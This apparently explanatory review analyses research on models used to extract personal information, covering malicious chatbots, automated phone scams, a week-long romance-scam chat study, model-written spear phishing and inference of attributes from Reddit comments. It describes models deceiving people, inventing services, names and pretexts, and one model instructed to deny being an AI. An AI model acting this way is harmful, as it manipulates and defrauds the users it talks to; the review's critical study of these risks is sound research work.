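The King's College London press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) states that malicious chatbots can lead users to reveal "up to 12.5 times more" personal information. It gives no calculation, and the figure does not appear in the text of the paper or in the slides. The "up to" suggests that the figure compares the most effective malicious chatbot with the benign one.

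If so, the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the benign chatbot's average, because that chatbot collected almost nothing. If its users revealed 0.8 details on average and the most effective malicious chatbot's users revealed ten, the ratio would be 12.5. If the benign average were 0.4 instead, the ratio would be 25. The trial's finding that all three malicious strategies collected significantly more than the benign one doesn't depend on this ratio.

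### The Beijing trial

Each of the London chatbots used a single strategy with every user, and none targeted a particular fact. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot that could target a chosen kind of information, such as financial or medical details, and adapt its approach to the user.

For each reply, a language model first read the conversation and estimated how willing the user was to share personal information and how precise they were when they did. A fixed rule then used the two estimates to pick a strategy. The chatbot could move gradually from a harmless subject to a sensitive one, say something wrong about the user for them to correct, mention what other people do, or mislead the user outright. The rule chose the gradual approach for users who seemed willing and precise, and deception for those who seemed neither. Finally, the system assessed how intrusive the draft reply would seem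 and reworded it to sound more considerate. Human elicitors use much the same techniques.

The team tested the profiling step on 200 conversations from ShareGPT and WildChat. The models' estimates agreed closely with a human annotator's, scoring between 0.80 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that a model can judge how forthcoming someone is, but the researchers needed participants to test whether it can use that judgement to get people to disclose more.

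The researchers recruited 84 people through posters in groups on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Their average age was just under 24, and 50 had a background in engineering or technology. Each person had nine conversations in Chinese about study, work and everyday life. Some talked to a chatbot that sought one particular kind of information, and others talked to one that sought personal information of any kind.

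Each of these settings had seven versions of the chatbot. Four used a single strategy, one adapted to the user, and one picked a strategy at random for each reply. The seventh was a baseline with no special strategy, but it still had the hidden goal of getting personal information and disguised its requests. If the researchers divided the 84 people evenly among the fourteen combinations of setting and version, each combination had six people. Each person had nine conversations, which makes the data look more plentiful than they are, because one unusually open participant affects nine results.

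The adaptive version obtained the kind of information it targeted in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 63.3% for the version that always used deception and 56.8% for the version that picked a strategy at random. The comparison with random choice is the most informative because both versions had the same four strategies, and only the adaptive one used its estimate of the user to choose between them. The difference of 16.5 percentage points suggests that profiling helps, but with perhaps six people in each group, it could easily be much smaller or larger in a bigger trial.

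The chatbot also obtained more of the targeted information when people talked about study and work than when they talked about everyday life. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work lead more naturally to subjects such as money and achievements.

### Two baselines for one chatbot

The paper's most prominent result is that strategies increased the elicitation of targeted information by 205.4%. This compares the strategies taken together, which obtained at least one targeted detail in 61.7% of conversations, with a baseline of 20.2%:

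$$\frac{61.7 - 20.2}{20.2} \approx 2.054$$

For the adaptive version alone, the paper uses a baseline of 32.7%, which gives an increase of 124.2%:

$$\frac{73.3 - 32.7}{32.7} \approx 1.242$$

The paper gives the same baseline chatbot a success rate of 20.2% in one calculation and 32.7% in the other, and never explains why. The 61.7% and 73.3% figures differ because the first covers all the strategies and the second only the best. However, the paper's separate success rates for the six versions with strategies average 57.1%, not 61.7%. The researchers most likely averaged their data in two different ways, for instance over conversations in one case and over people in the other.

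The choice of baseline matters less than it appears from the percentage increases, because the gap is about 41 percentage points in both comparisons. The relative increase is larger in the first mainly because its baseline is smaller. Comparing the adaptive version's 73.3% with the 20.2% baseline would give an increase of 263%, but that figure is meaningless because it mixes the two calculations.

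The version that mentioned what other people do reportedly succeeded in 53.5% of conversations, yet it obtained an average of only 0.31 targeted details per conversation. If more than half of the conversations had produced at least one such detail, the average would be above 0.5. One of these numbers must be wrong or measure something else, which is a reason not to rely on the exact ranking of the strategies.

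When the chatbot had no particular target, strategies raised the share of conversations with any disclosure from 53.5% to 85.9%, which the paper reports as a 60.6% increase. The number of details per conversation rose about 31%, from 1.73 to 2.26.

The Beijing trial measures how much the strategies add to a chatbot that is already secretly seeking personal information. It doesn't show how much more a malicious chatbot gets than a benign one, because it didn't include a benign one. Zhang and colleagues left it out because the London trial had already found that people disclosed little to a benign chatbot, but the London participants were older and mostly Western, and they used different models.

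The researchers also did not check whether the answers were true, to protect participants' anonymity. Participants confirmed afterwards that they had used genuine information. This is somewhat reassuring because self-reports in the London trial were mostly accurate, but that trial also found that people lied much more to some chatbots than to others. A strategy that scores higher on a simple count of answers could therefore be producing more false ones.

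### Stealth, model size and sensitive data

Zhang and colleagues present their chatbot as stealthier than the London chatbots, whose users complained about excessive questions. The comparison is fair for the direct and user-benefit chatbots, but much less convincing for the reciprocal one, which people trusted as much as a benign chatbot.

Their paper also reports that users rated the adaptive version of the manipulative chatbot as more trustworthy when it would accept any information. When it sought specific information, the overall tests found no significant differences between versions in trust or satisfaction. Both comparisons were with a baseline chatbot that was itself malicious and disguised. The groups were also so small that the tests could have missed a real drop in trust. The evidence that users missed the manipulation comes from these ratings and from their comments. Many thought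 that the chatbot needed their answers, and one found it hard to refuse something so enthusiastic. Others complained that some versions wandered off topic, possibly because a strategy was working badly.

The two trials' results on model size differ but are compatible. In London, the large Llama model obtained significantly more personal information than either small model. In Beijing, the system performed about as well with a large Qwen model, one about a tenth of its size, or GPT-4o, with no significant difference between them. But the Beijing team used these models only for profiling, choosing strategies and disguising requests. GPT-4o wrote every reply that users saw, to keep the quality of the writing constant. A small model may therefore be good enough to plan an approach, while a larger one is better at holding the conversation.

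In London, the larger model obtained more personal information partly because it tended to ask several personal questions in a row, not only because it conversed better. Its users were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, but they didn't see it as a greater privacy risk. Mistral 7B obtained the least, largely because it asked less often.

The Beijing chatbot was better at getting sensitive information. It targeted six kinds, and its success rate ranged from 98.4% for lifestyle and behaviour to 43.7% for authenticating information, which can help prove who someone is. Chatbots without a target never obtained authenticating information. This suggests that ordinary chats seldom lead to such details, and that an operator who wants them has to steer the conversation towards them.

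In one of the Beijing conversations, a student who was struggling to revise for exams mentioned being distracted by a game. The chatbot offered personalised reminders, a service it had made up, and the student gave it a phone number. In another, a participant wanted help organising files in a company's internal system, and the chatbot claimed it could synchronise them if it had the login details. The participant refused because company policy forbade sharing passwords, and the chatbot dropped the subject and went on helping. The second pretext was as plausible as the first. Knowing the rule beforehand seems to have protected this participant, who could apply it without having to work out whether the chatbot was honest.

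The London chatbots obtained mostly less sensitive facts, but this doesn't show that they were less able to get sensitive ones. Their instructions asked for personal information in general, which people could provide by naming a hobby and a country. A fair comparison would give both kinds of chatbot the same target and check the answers. Safeguards built into the models did not prevent the chatbots from seeking personal information in either trial.

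Neither trial appears to have a published replication with newer models. The trials used models from 2023 and 2024, and since the largest model in London obtained the most personal information, more capable ones might obtain even more. They might also refuse more often, or ask so fluently that users complain less. The benign comparison also needs updating, because ordinary chatbots now share some of the reciprocal chatbot's manner. In the logs behind *Bowling with ChatGPT*, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like touches, such as sympathy or claims to be glad, rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by late 2025. If a friendly manner encourages disclosure, people may already be telling ordinary chatbots more than they told the benign one in London.

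## Phone calls and week-long chats run by models

People in the London and Beijing trials knew they were talking to a chatbot. Most fraudsters would rather their victims believed they were dealing with a person, and two further experiments tested models that hid that they were AI. One used a model to make short phone calls, and the other used one to exchange text messages with people for a week.

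### The ViKing phone calls

Vishing, or phishing by phone, normally needs a human caller for every conversation, which limits how many people a gang can reach. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) describes ViKing, a system that makes the calls by itself. The operator supplies a phone number, the name of the person to call, an identity for the system to assume and the information to get. Software transcribes what the person says, GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it. The researchers built ViKing using only commercial services and about 1,000 lines of their own code.

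The researchers could not ethically trick strangers out of real secrets, so they recruited 240 English speakers through Prolific to play secretaries at a fictitious company. Each participant had a page of public and sensitive information about the company and took three calls in random order, without being told that a machine was calling. Two callers, a courier and a possible business partner, asked only for public information. The third tried to get a secret by posing as another firm's chief executive to get the direct number of the secretary's own chief executive, as IT support to get a password, or as the personnel department to get a social security number.

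The malicious caller asked directly for the information and hid only the reason for asking, so these calls count as elicitation only under the Army's looser definition.

ViKing got the secret from 124 of the 240 people, or 52%. The rate depended heavily on what the researchers had told participants beforehand:

| Instructions | Chief executive's number (20 people) | Social security number (20 people) | Password (20 people) | All 60 people |
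|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act professionally | 18 | 14 | 14 | 46 (77%) |
| Also, give no sensitive information to unknown callers | 17 | 10 | 8 | 35 (58%) |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 8 | 8 | 7 | 23 (38%) |
| Also, a video saying that phone fraudsters had already attacked the company | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 (33%) |

The general warning did almost nothing to protect the chief executive's number. Disclosure fell by half only when the instructions listed direct phone numbers as private. The video made little further difference, and the drop from 23 people to 20 could easily be chance. Participants probably hadn't thought of a boss's number as a secret before the instructions mentioned it. In the Beijing trial, too, the participant who refused to hand over a password was following a specific company rule.

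The researchers recruited the four groups one after another, so the people who signed up later may have differed from those who signed up earlier, but this is unlikely to explain a fall from 77% to 33%. The warnings also led some participants in the later groups to refuse to give even public information to harmless callers.

Of the 116 people who kept the secret, about half refused outright and only three made something up. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. The researchers counted these calls as failed attempts, although a real fraudster could have accepted the transfer or sent the email.

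### What invented secrets can show

As in the Scharff experiments, participants had nothing real to lose, and their role here was to help callers. One participant, who worked for an IT company, wrote that their employer never gives out the chief executive's direct number, but they gave it out in the experiment anyway. Participants like this make the success rate higher than it would be in a real office.

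Other features of the experiment probably lowered it. Participants knew they were in a study, and the team recruited only people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception, so they had more reason to expect a trick than a secretary at work would. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, and Figueiredo and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over directly to the real world.

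Comparisons between the four groups are more informative than any single percentage, because everyone played the same role with the same invented secrets. The experiment is good evidence that specific instructions protect people better than vague ones, and it shows that a model can keep up a deceptive phone call with a person who answers unpredictably. It doesn't measure what share of real employees would give up a real password.

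The 52% also applies only to people who took all the calls. Of 1,099 volunteers who opened the study, 781 left without submitting anything. The researchers suspect that many had reserved several studies at once, but some may have left because the study asked for their phone number. The team also excluded 20 people who let an answering machine take a call, though a fraudster would have to count them as failures.

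ViKing was not very good at passing for a person. After learning that the caller was an AI, 82% of participants said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges, and only nine said they never had. Hindsight probably inflated the 82%, since participants already knew the truth when they were asked. But if the figure is even roughly right, many people gave a secret to a caller they suspected was a machine. Companies already use automated callers, so a slightly robotic voice may not strike people as a sign of fraud. A more realistic voice might still draw out more secrets, since participants who found ViKing's voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to have given up theirs.

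The paper also reports that longer calls succeeded less often, and suggests that they gave people more time to notice something wrong. A simpler explanation is that success made calls shorter, because the model had instructions to end the call once it had the secret.

### A human caller and the cost of a success

The main experiment had no human callers, but the team separately hired a professional ethical hacker, someone companies pay to test their defences, to phone 20 new participants who had all received the strongest warning. The hacker asked only for the social security number. Ten people gave it up, compared with eight of the 20 whom ViKing had asked for it.

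The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.525), and Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 20 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly range from about 41 percentage points in the hacker's favour to 21 in ViKing's. The comparison also involves only one hacker, who may have been better or worse than most.

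The team had worked out the costs in an earlier version of the paper. Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, put the average malicious call at 38.5 cents, most of it for the synthetic voice. Dividing by the success rate gives the cost of each success, first for people without a warning and then for those with the strongest one:

$$\frac{\$0.385}{46/60} \approx \$0.50 \qquad \frac{\$0.385}{20/60} \approx \$1.16$$

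The conclusion of the same version gives slightly lower figures, $0.38 to $1.13, without explaining them. Warnings therefore more than doubled the cost of obtaining a secret, but it stayed very low. The estimate leaves out the work of building the system, finding names and numbers, and turning a secret into money. It also doesn't account for how much each success is worth, and a chief executive's phone number is presumably worth less than a password.

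### A larger study with recorded calls

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. The participants didn't talk to anyone. Some recordings used AI voices and others used human ones. Overall, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, and the rate reached 36% when the caller claimed to be a relative in distress. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones.

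The 16.5% is compatible with ViKing's 52% because the two studies measured different things. ViKing's participants actually disclosed a secret, but an invented one. The American participants imagined a loss of their own and only predicted what they would do, and the 16.5% includes people who were unsure. A recording also can't respond to doubts or change its approach, so the American study tested a voice and a script more than a conversation. It does provide a much stronger basis for comparing voices than ViKing's 20 human calls.

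Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main danger at present is cheap automation rather than superhuman persuasion. They estimate that a human caller on American wages would lose about $27 an hour, while the profitable AI voices would earn $1 to $3. At that rate, a fraudster would have to run the system non-stop for months to recover the cost of building it. The comparison with American wages also overstates AI's advantage because, as Figueiredo and colleagues point out, vishing gangs tend to use call centres in poorer countries, where human callers cost much less.

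### A week of text messages

A phone call gives a model only a minute or two to win someone's trust. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested what a model could do in a week. They studied romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone for weeks before steering them into a fake investment. The team concluded from interviews with scam-industry insiders that most of the labour goes into friendly text chat, so they simulated that stage.

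The researchers told volunteers from a university community that they were studying how people form relationships online. Each volunteer had two partners on WhatsApp for seven days and agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human and the other was a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra software that made it text more like a person. The software delayed replies, broke up long messages, kept notes from day to day and restarted the conversation after a silence. The model had instructions to deny being an AI.

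Both partners followed a plan for building trust based on scammers' own manuals, but not the same script. The model began with small talk, moved on to more personal subjects, and pretended to be ill on the fourth day to win sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. This request stood in for a real scammer's investment pitch.

Twenty-two people finished the week and rated both partners on standard questionnaires. They trusted the model more overall (p = 0.007; a gap this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand if people trusted the two equally). The model's lead was clearest in emotional trust (p = 0.004) and sense of connection (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online conversation, but those differences could more easily be due to chance. Because every participant rated both partners, the result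 can't be due to one partner having met more trusting people, which makes it stronger than a comparison between two separate groups of 11.

A few participants wondered during the week whether the model was human. One asked the model whether it was using AI to write its messages, and accepted its reply that it was typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The question was also much easier than the one a real victim faces, because participants knew that exactly one partner was an AI and about 11 would have been right by guessing.

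### Ten people against four

The model's request to install an app succeeded with 46% of participants, compared with 18% for the human's. In a group of 22, those rates correspond to about 10 people and four people.

Percentages from so few people are very uncertain. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 65%, and four out of 22 with a true rate between about 7% and 39%. The paper calls the difference significant but reports no statistical test.

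Since everyone received both requests, a proper test looks at the people who agreed to one and refused the other. Suppose all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. Then six people agreed only to the model's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a split at least that lopsided would have a probability of:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

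That is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But if just one of those four people turned the model down, the split becomes seven against one, and the probability rises above the threshold:

$$2 \times \frac{1 + 8}{2^8} \approx 0.07$$

The paper doesn't report how many people agreed to both, so whether the difference passes the test may depend on what a single participant did.

### Differences between the two partners

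Even if the gap is real, persuasiveness may not be the cause. The human recommended a puzzle app and the model a productivity app, and each gave a different reason. Some people would prefer one app to the other. The model had also prepared participants for its recommendation by mentioning two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve the app. The researchers could have ruled out much of this by swapping the apps for half of the participants. They disclose the difference in a footnote but don't discuss it among the study's limitations.

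The human partners were university staff or associates who participated as part of their regular work, after six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and that forced labourers are desperate to succeed, so the human results probably underestimate what a criminal gang can do. This weakens the comparison in the headline figures, because a model that beats briefly trained staff and associates may not beat professional scammers.

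Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model, roughly two to four times as many as they sent to the human. Some of the model's advantage may therefore have come from having more time to chat. One participant described its company as "almost addictive". The advantage would still be useful to an operator, since other work doesn't limit a model's availability. But the result doesn't show whether a human with the same free time would have done as well.

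Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, which the researchers attribute to a lack of time or interest rather than harm. Loss of interest still bears on the outcome, because a real victim who gets bored also stops replying. If all ten counted as refusals, the compliance rates would fall to 31% for the model and 13% for the human. The people who stayed had also promised to chat every day. Gressel and colleagues respond that participants often chatted for longer than the minimum, but accept that the study can't show how well a model holds someone's attention in the first exchanges, when it is easily lost.

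Participants also had an unusual reason to trust both partners, who had introduced themselves as part of the study team. Someone who installs an app at a researcher's request on the last day of a study may just be trying to cooperate. This probably raised both rates by an unknown amount.

The researchers argue that their university participants know more about technology than typical victims, who might therefore be easier to deceive. The participants may be better at spotting a fake, but people who volunteer to spend a week chatting with strangers are probably more open to doing so than most.

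*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites the compliance figures as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators, but doesn't mention that the study had 22 participants or that the apps differed.

### Compliance is not disclosure

Installing an app is also different from revealing personal information. Someone might tell a sympathetic partner about a divorce but refuse to install anything, or install a free app after saying little about themselves. The questionnaires give only indirect evidence of disclosure. One item asked whether participants felt comfortable sharing personal details with each partner, but it belonged to the online trust scale, on which the model's lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). The emotional trust scale, where the lead was clearer, asked whether they could confide in the partner. The team recorded every chat and could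 have counted what people disclosed to each partner, as Zhan and colleagues did in London, but the paper doesn't report this.

Simulated users make much larger experiments possible. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), ten models played the seller in a scam that offers a free item to anyone who pays for delivery in advance. The buyer paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. The buyers were copies of the same models, so this rate is much better evidence of how readily the models will run the scam than of how often people would fall for it.

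Only the cautious type of simulated buyer, who wanted to know who the seller was, resisted much. The most willing sellers overcame this by inventing names and phone numbers. ViKing also invented a name when a human participant asked whether the caller knew what the chief executive was called. The participant had the real name on the page in front of them and ended the call.

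## Phishing emails written by models

A caller can try to recover from a mistake, but the writer of a phishing email usually gets only one message, so the pretext and the facts about the target have to be right before the target opens it. Experiments with phishing emails are therefore good tests of whether a model can research a person and turn the results into a plausible story. They are weaker evidence about elicitation, because most of them count only clicks on a link, which happen before the target discloses anything.

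### The 2024 experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference point. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. Participants gave their affiliation and field of work. For half of them, a GPT-4o system searched the web, usually stopping after two to five sources, and wrote a profile of the person's projects, interests and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profile to write an email containing a link.

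The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four kinds of email. The counts below are the ones that match the published percentages.

| Email | People who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, lightly adapted | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Written by human experts | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Researched and written by models | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| The same, with human corrections | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The models' emails clearly beat the generic spam. Even with groups this small, the true gap is probably at least 20 percentage points. The tie with the human experts is much less certain, since the data are compatible with either side leading by about 28 points.

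The experts and the models also did different jobs. The experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group, while the models researched each person separately. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that a formatting error changed how the link looked in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received the faulty version clicked. That leaves about five clicks among the other 13 people, or 38%, so the experts' email might have had a lower click rate than the models' emails without the error.

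Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity after signing up, and the researchers suggest that the true click rates were higher because some people never checked their email. But they counted someone as active only if the person clicked or claimed the gift card for taking part. Anyone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot about the gift card would be counted as inactive, just like someone who never opened it.

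A 54% click rate is also less remarkable than it sounds. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) reports an experiment from years before ChatGPT, in which 1,350 students each received one of three phishing emails. The click rates for the three emails were 42%, 45% and 78%. Changing the pretext changed the click rate by up to 36 percentage points within one university, so the click rate for a particular email sent to a particular group is a poor measure of a model's general skill.

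### What the research step achieved

The part of the 2024 experiment most relevant to elicitation is the system's research on its targets. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In another 8%, the system found the right person but little useful information, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person. Participants had made the research easier by stating where they worked or studied and in what field, which helps distinguish people who share a name.

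When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, they spent about 23 minutes per person on research and ten on the email. The automated version cost roughly four cents per email. The models never refused to do the research, perhaps because looking someone up is an ordinary request.

*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and security, describes a system that collected people's email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and their phone numbers with 71.4%.

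### What a click is worth

To estimate whether AI phishing pays, Heiding and colleagues had to work out what happens after the click. They wrote the expected revenue from one email as

$$r = m \times p \times q$$

where $m$ is the money from a successful fraud, $p$ is the chance that the target clicks and $q$ is the chance that a click leads to a payment. They took $136 for $m$ from industry estimates and measured $p$ in their experiment. For $q$ they found no credible figure in the phishing literature, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which run from 0.6% to 7.9%. For the fully automated emails this gives:

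$$136 \times 0.538 \times 0.006 \approx \$0.44 \qquad 136 \times 0.538 \times 0.079 \approx \$5.78$$

The upper estimate is 13 times the lower one, and the difference comes entirely from a number that nobody had measured for phishing. Later research has not focused on this gap either. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work studied only the messages, not the websites they link to. Elicitation also happens after first contact, in the part of the attack that $q$ represents.

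### Older volunteers in California

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test model-written emails on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club. Each volunteer received one to three emails, for a total of 268. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of about 4.5% per email.

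The paper calls these 12 people "compromised", but the link only opened a page explaining the study, and they revealed nothing by clicking it. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam before his bank blocked it.

The California emails came from templates, one of which offered free coffee at a charity event, whereas the 2024 emails drew on research into each person. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which the researchers think made them more careful. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that older people are harder to deceive than students. No group received emails written by people, so the study can't show what the models added.

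Eight of the 12 clicks came from emails written by Meta's model, and none came from the 33 emails written by OpenAI's. This is weak evidence of a difference between models, because 33 emails would produce only one or two clicks at the average rate.

### Trials on thousands of employees

Employers' phishing drills can test far more people than studies that rely on volunteers. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university, using emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation. According to the review in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation*, the model's emails were as effective as those written by communications professionals. Some employees clicked and entered data, and 34 of them later answered questions about why.

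Unlike that experiment, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tailored emails to individuals, covering 3,310 of the 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Given only an email address, their system read the first five search results for it, wrote a profile, chose a false sender and wrote the email, all for about three cents. The researchers used fairly small models that an attacker could run privately. They found public information about only 52% of the employees, so the rest could receive only generic emails.

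The personalised emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by a model and 4.1% for one written by a person. The researchers conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate.

The comparison is uneven, however, because most people who received a generic email had no public information, and people like that clicked less often on the model's generic email. Some of their accounts may have been inactive. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

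| Public information about the recipient | Personalised by a model | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Most | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None found | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

The average rates over the first three rows are 10.4%, 6.8% and 4.9%. (The first is slightly above 10.0% because it excludes undelivered emails.) On this comparison, personalised emails did about 1.5 to 2 times as well as generic ones. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the topics, since the personalised emails were mostly about things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were a survey invitation and a password notice.

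Personalisation added almost nothing for the people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles so heavily that the personal details became less noticeable. But the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one, a difference that seems too small to halve the click rate. People with many search results may also be established academics who have learned to ignore dubious conference invitations because they get so many.

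A human writer did much better. A senior researcher with experience of phishing spent five minutes reading about each of 100 employees and two minutes writing each email, using the same false senders as the models. Of the 99 people who received these emails, 24 clicked. The human and the models could find the same facts, so the human's advantage probably came from choosing which facts to use and what story to build on them.

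This result is consistent with the tie in the 2024 experiment, because the Braunschweig expert wrote to each person individually and the models there were weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models, so newer systems would probably narrow the gap. All employees had received a phishing warning a week before the emails began, which probably lowered every rate.

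### Ratings of realism and suspicion

Two other papers from 2026 look more closely at personal details, but neither measured behaviour.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working Americans for details about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote each of them phishing emails at four levels of personalisation. The participants, who knew the emails were fake, rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

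The share of people who said they would open the link was 31.9% when the email mentioned only their workplace. It was 36.4% when the email added their name and job title, and 36.3% when it also added their duties, neither clearly different from 31.9%. It rose to 43.0% when the email also mentioned a colleague and a real shared project. Mentioning a colleague or a project may therefore matter more than the facts on a staff page, but the experiment added both at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

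A third of participants' comments about personalisation described it as a reason for suspicion, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One person rejected an email, explaining, "I don't do lesson plans." The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so the model introduced errors like this when it added to those facts.

For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) collected posts from 200 public Instagram accounts and had five models write almost 18,000 phishing emails to the owners. They did not send any of the emails. They estimate that 10 to 15 posts give a model enough material.

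Seventy paid participants judged a sample of the emails in place of the account owners. The models' emails averaged 2.75 on a five-point scale of suspicion, and real phishing emails averaged 4.44. The participants who saw the models' emails found them slightly less suspicious than harmless business emails, which they rated 3.11 on average.

This probably overstates how well the emails would work on their intended targets. The typical email contained only one or two real facts about the account owner, and the model had invented most of the other names and places. The account owner can spot an invented friend or event that a stranger can't, and such mistakes made participants in Francia and colleagues' study suspicious.

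### From a click to a conversation

Researching a target is the skill tested in these experiments that carries over most easily to elicitation. An operator who had only a user's name or email address could have a model gather the facts needed for an opening like Scharff's for a few cents.

A chatbot, like a phishing email, needs a pretext, meaning a reason for making contact that suits the target. The Braunschweig trial suggests that models were still well behind a skilled person at choosing one. But a chatbot depends less on getting the pretext right at the first attempt. An email with a wrong detail has probably failed, whereas a chatbot can apologise, or let the target correct the mistake and gain information from the correction.

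These experiments don't test whether models can adapt to replies or sustain trust, because contact ended with the link and an email has to be believable only until the recipient clicks. Heiding and Lermen warn that models can hold conversations that build trust over days or weeks before asking for money or secrets, but their experiment didn't test this. The phone calls and week-long chats are better evidence on both points.

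Whether people click a link is also a poor predictor of whether they will disclose information. Clicking takes a moment and feels harmless, while typing a password or describing an illness gives the target time to reconsider. In Francia and colleagues' study, 76% of participants' comments about what an email asked them to do counted against the email, and many singled out requests for passwords or sensitive documents. Someone who follows a link to a supposed conference may well close the page when it asks for a date of birth.

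Click rates can also miss successful elicitation. Suppose an email asks a school employee to approve a catering order, and she replies that she doesn't handle events and that the sender should try Dana in the facilities office, who is away until Monday. A phishing trial would record a failure because she clicked on nothing, but the sender has learned who handles the orders and when that person will be away.

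## Inferring personal attributes from what people write

A chatbot doesn't need a direct answer if something else in the reply reveals the fact, as the remark about a "hook turn" revealed that the writer was in Melbourne. Many people in Melbourne would have spotted that clue too, but a model can recognise local habits from a great many cities, and each extra comment it reads adds almost nothing to the cost of running it.

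Most clues are weaker than this. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of rent worries, part-time work and university deadlines. Each of these fits millions of people, but someone who writes about all three is probably a student, fairly young and short of money.

### The Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of how well language models can infer personal attributes from text. They read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, looking for each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The researchers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the nine models they tested saw only the comments.

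GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on income (63%). Smaller models did worse, with Llama 2 7B scoring 51% and Llama 2 70B scoring 66%. The team estimates that models did the work at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed of human readers.

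The 85.5% figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the researchers, who never asked the Reddit users whether the answers were right. If a misleading clue led both GPT-4 and the researchers to the same wrong answer, it would count as a success. The figure also covers only the 1,066 facts that the researchers felt fairly sure about, or about two per profile out of a possible eight. GPT-4 therefore probably had a much lower chance of working out a particular fact about a particular Reddit user. The comments also came from forums that the researchers had picked because people were likely to reveal something about themselves there.

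Khan and colleagues address the first of these problems with 208 Reddit users who had displayed their own age and sex on the site, removing comments that stated either fact directly. GPT-4o, using Staab and colleagues' approach, still got 92.1% of the answers right, although guessing would get sex right about half the time. On invented profiles covering all eight attributes, three methods scored between 86.7% and 88.7%. Although these results are recent, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do slightly better.

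Khan and colleagues also traced which posts the guesses depended on. For a typical Reddit user, their system cited only about 3% of the posts. Given those posts alone, a model got 51.9% of the answers right, compared with 7.5% when given the same number of random posts. If a few remarks reveal this much, a chatbot that can steer a conversation to the right subjects may not need a long history.

### What asking adds

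Staab and colleagues ran an early test of this idea by simulating chats in which one copy of GPT-4 tried to draw out facts that another was withholding. Over 224 conversations, the first copy's top guess was right 59.2% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for age, at 49.6%.

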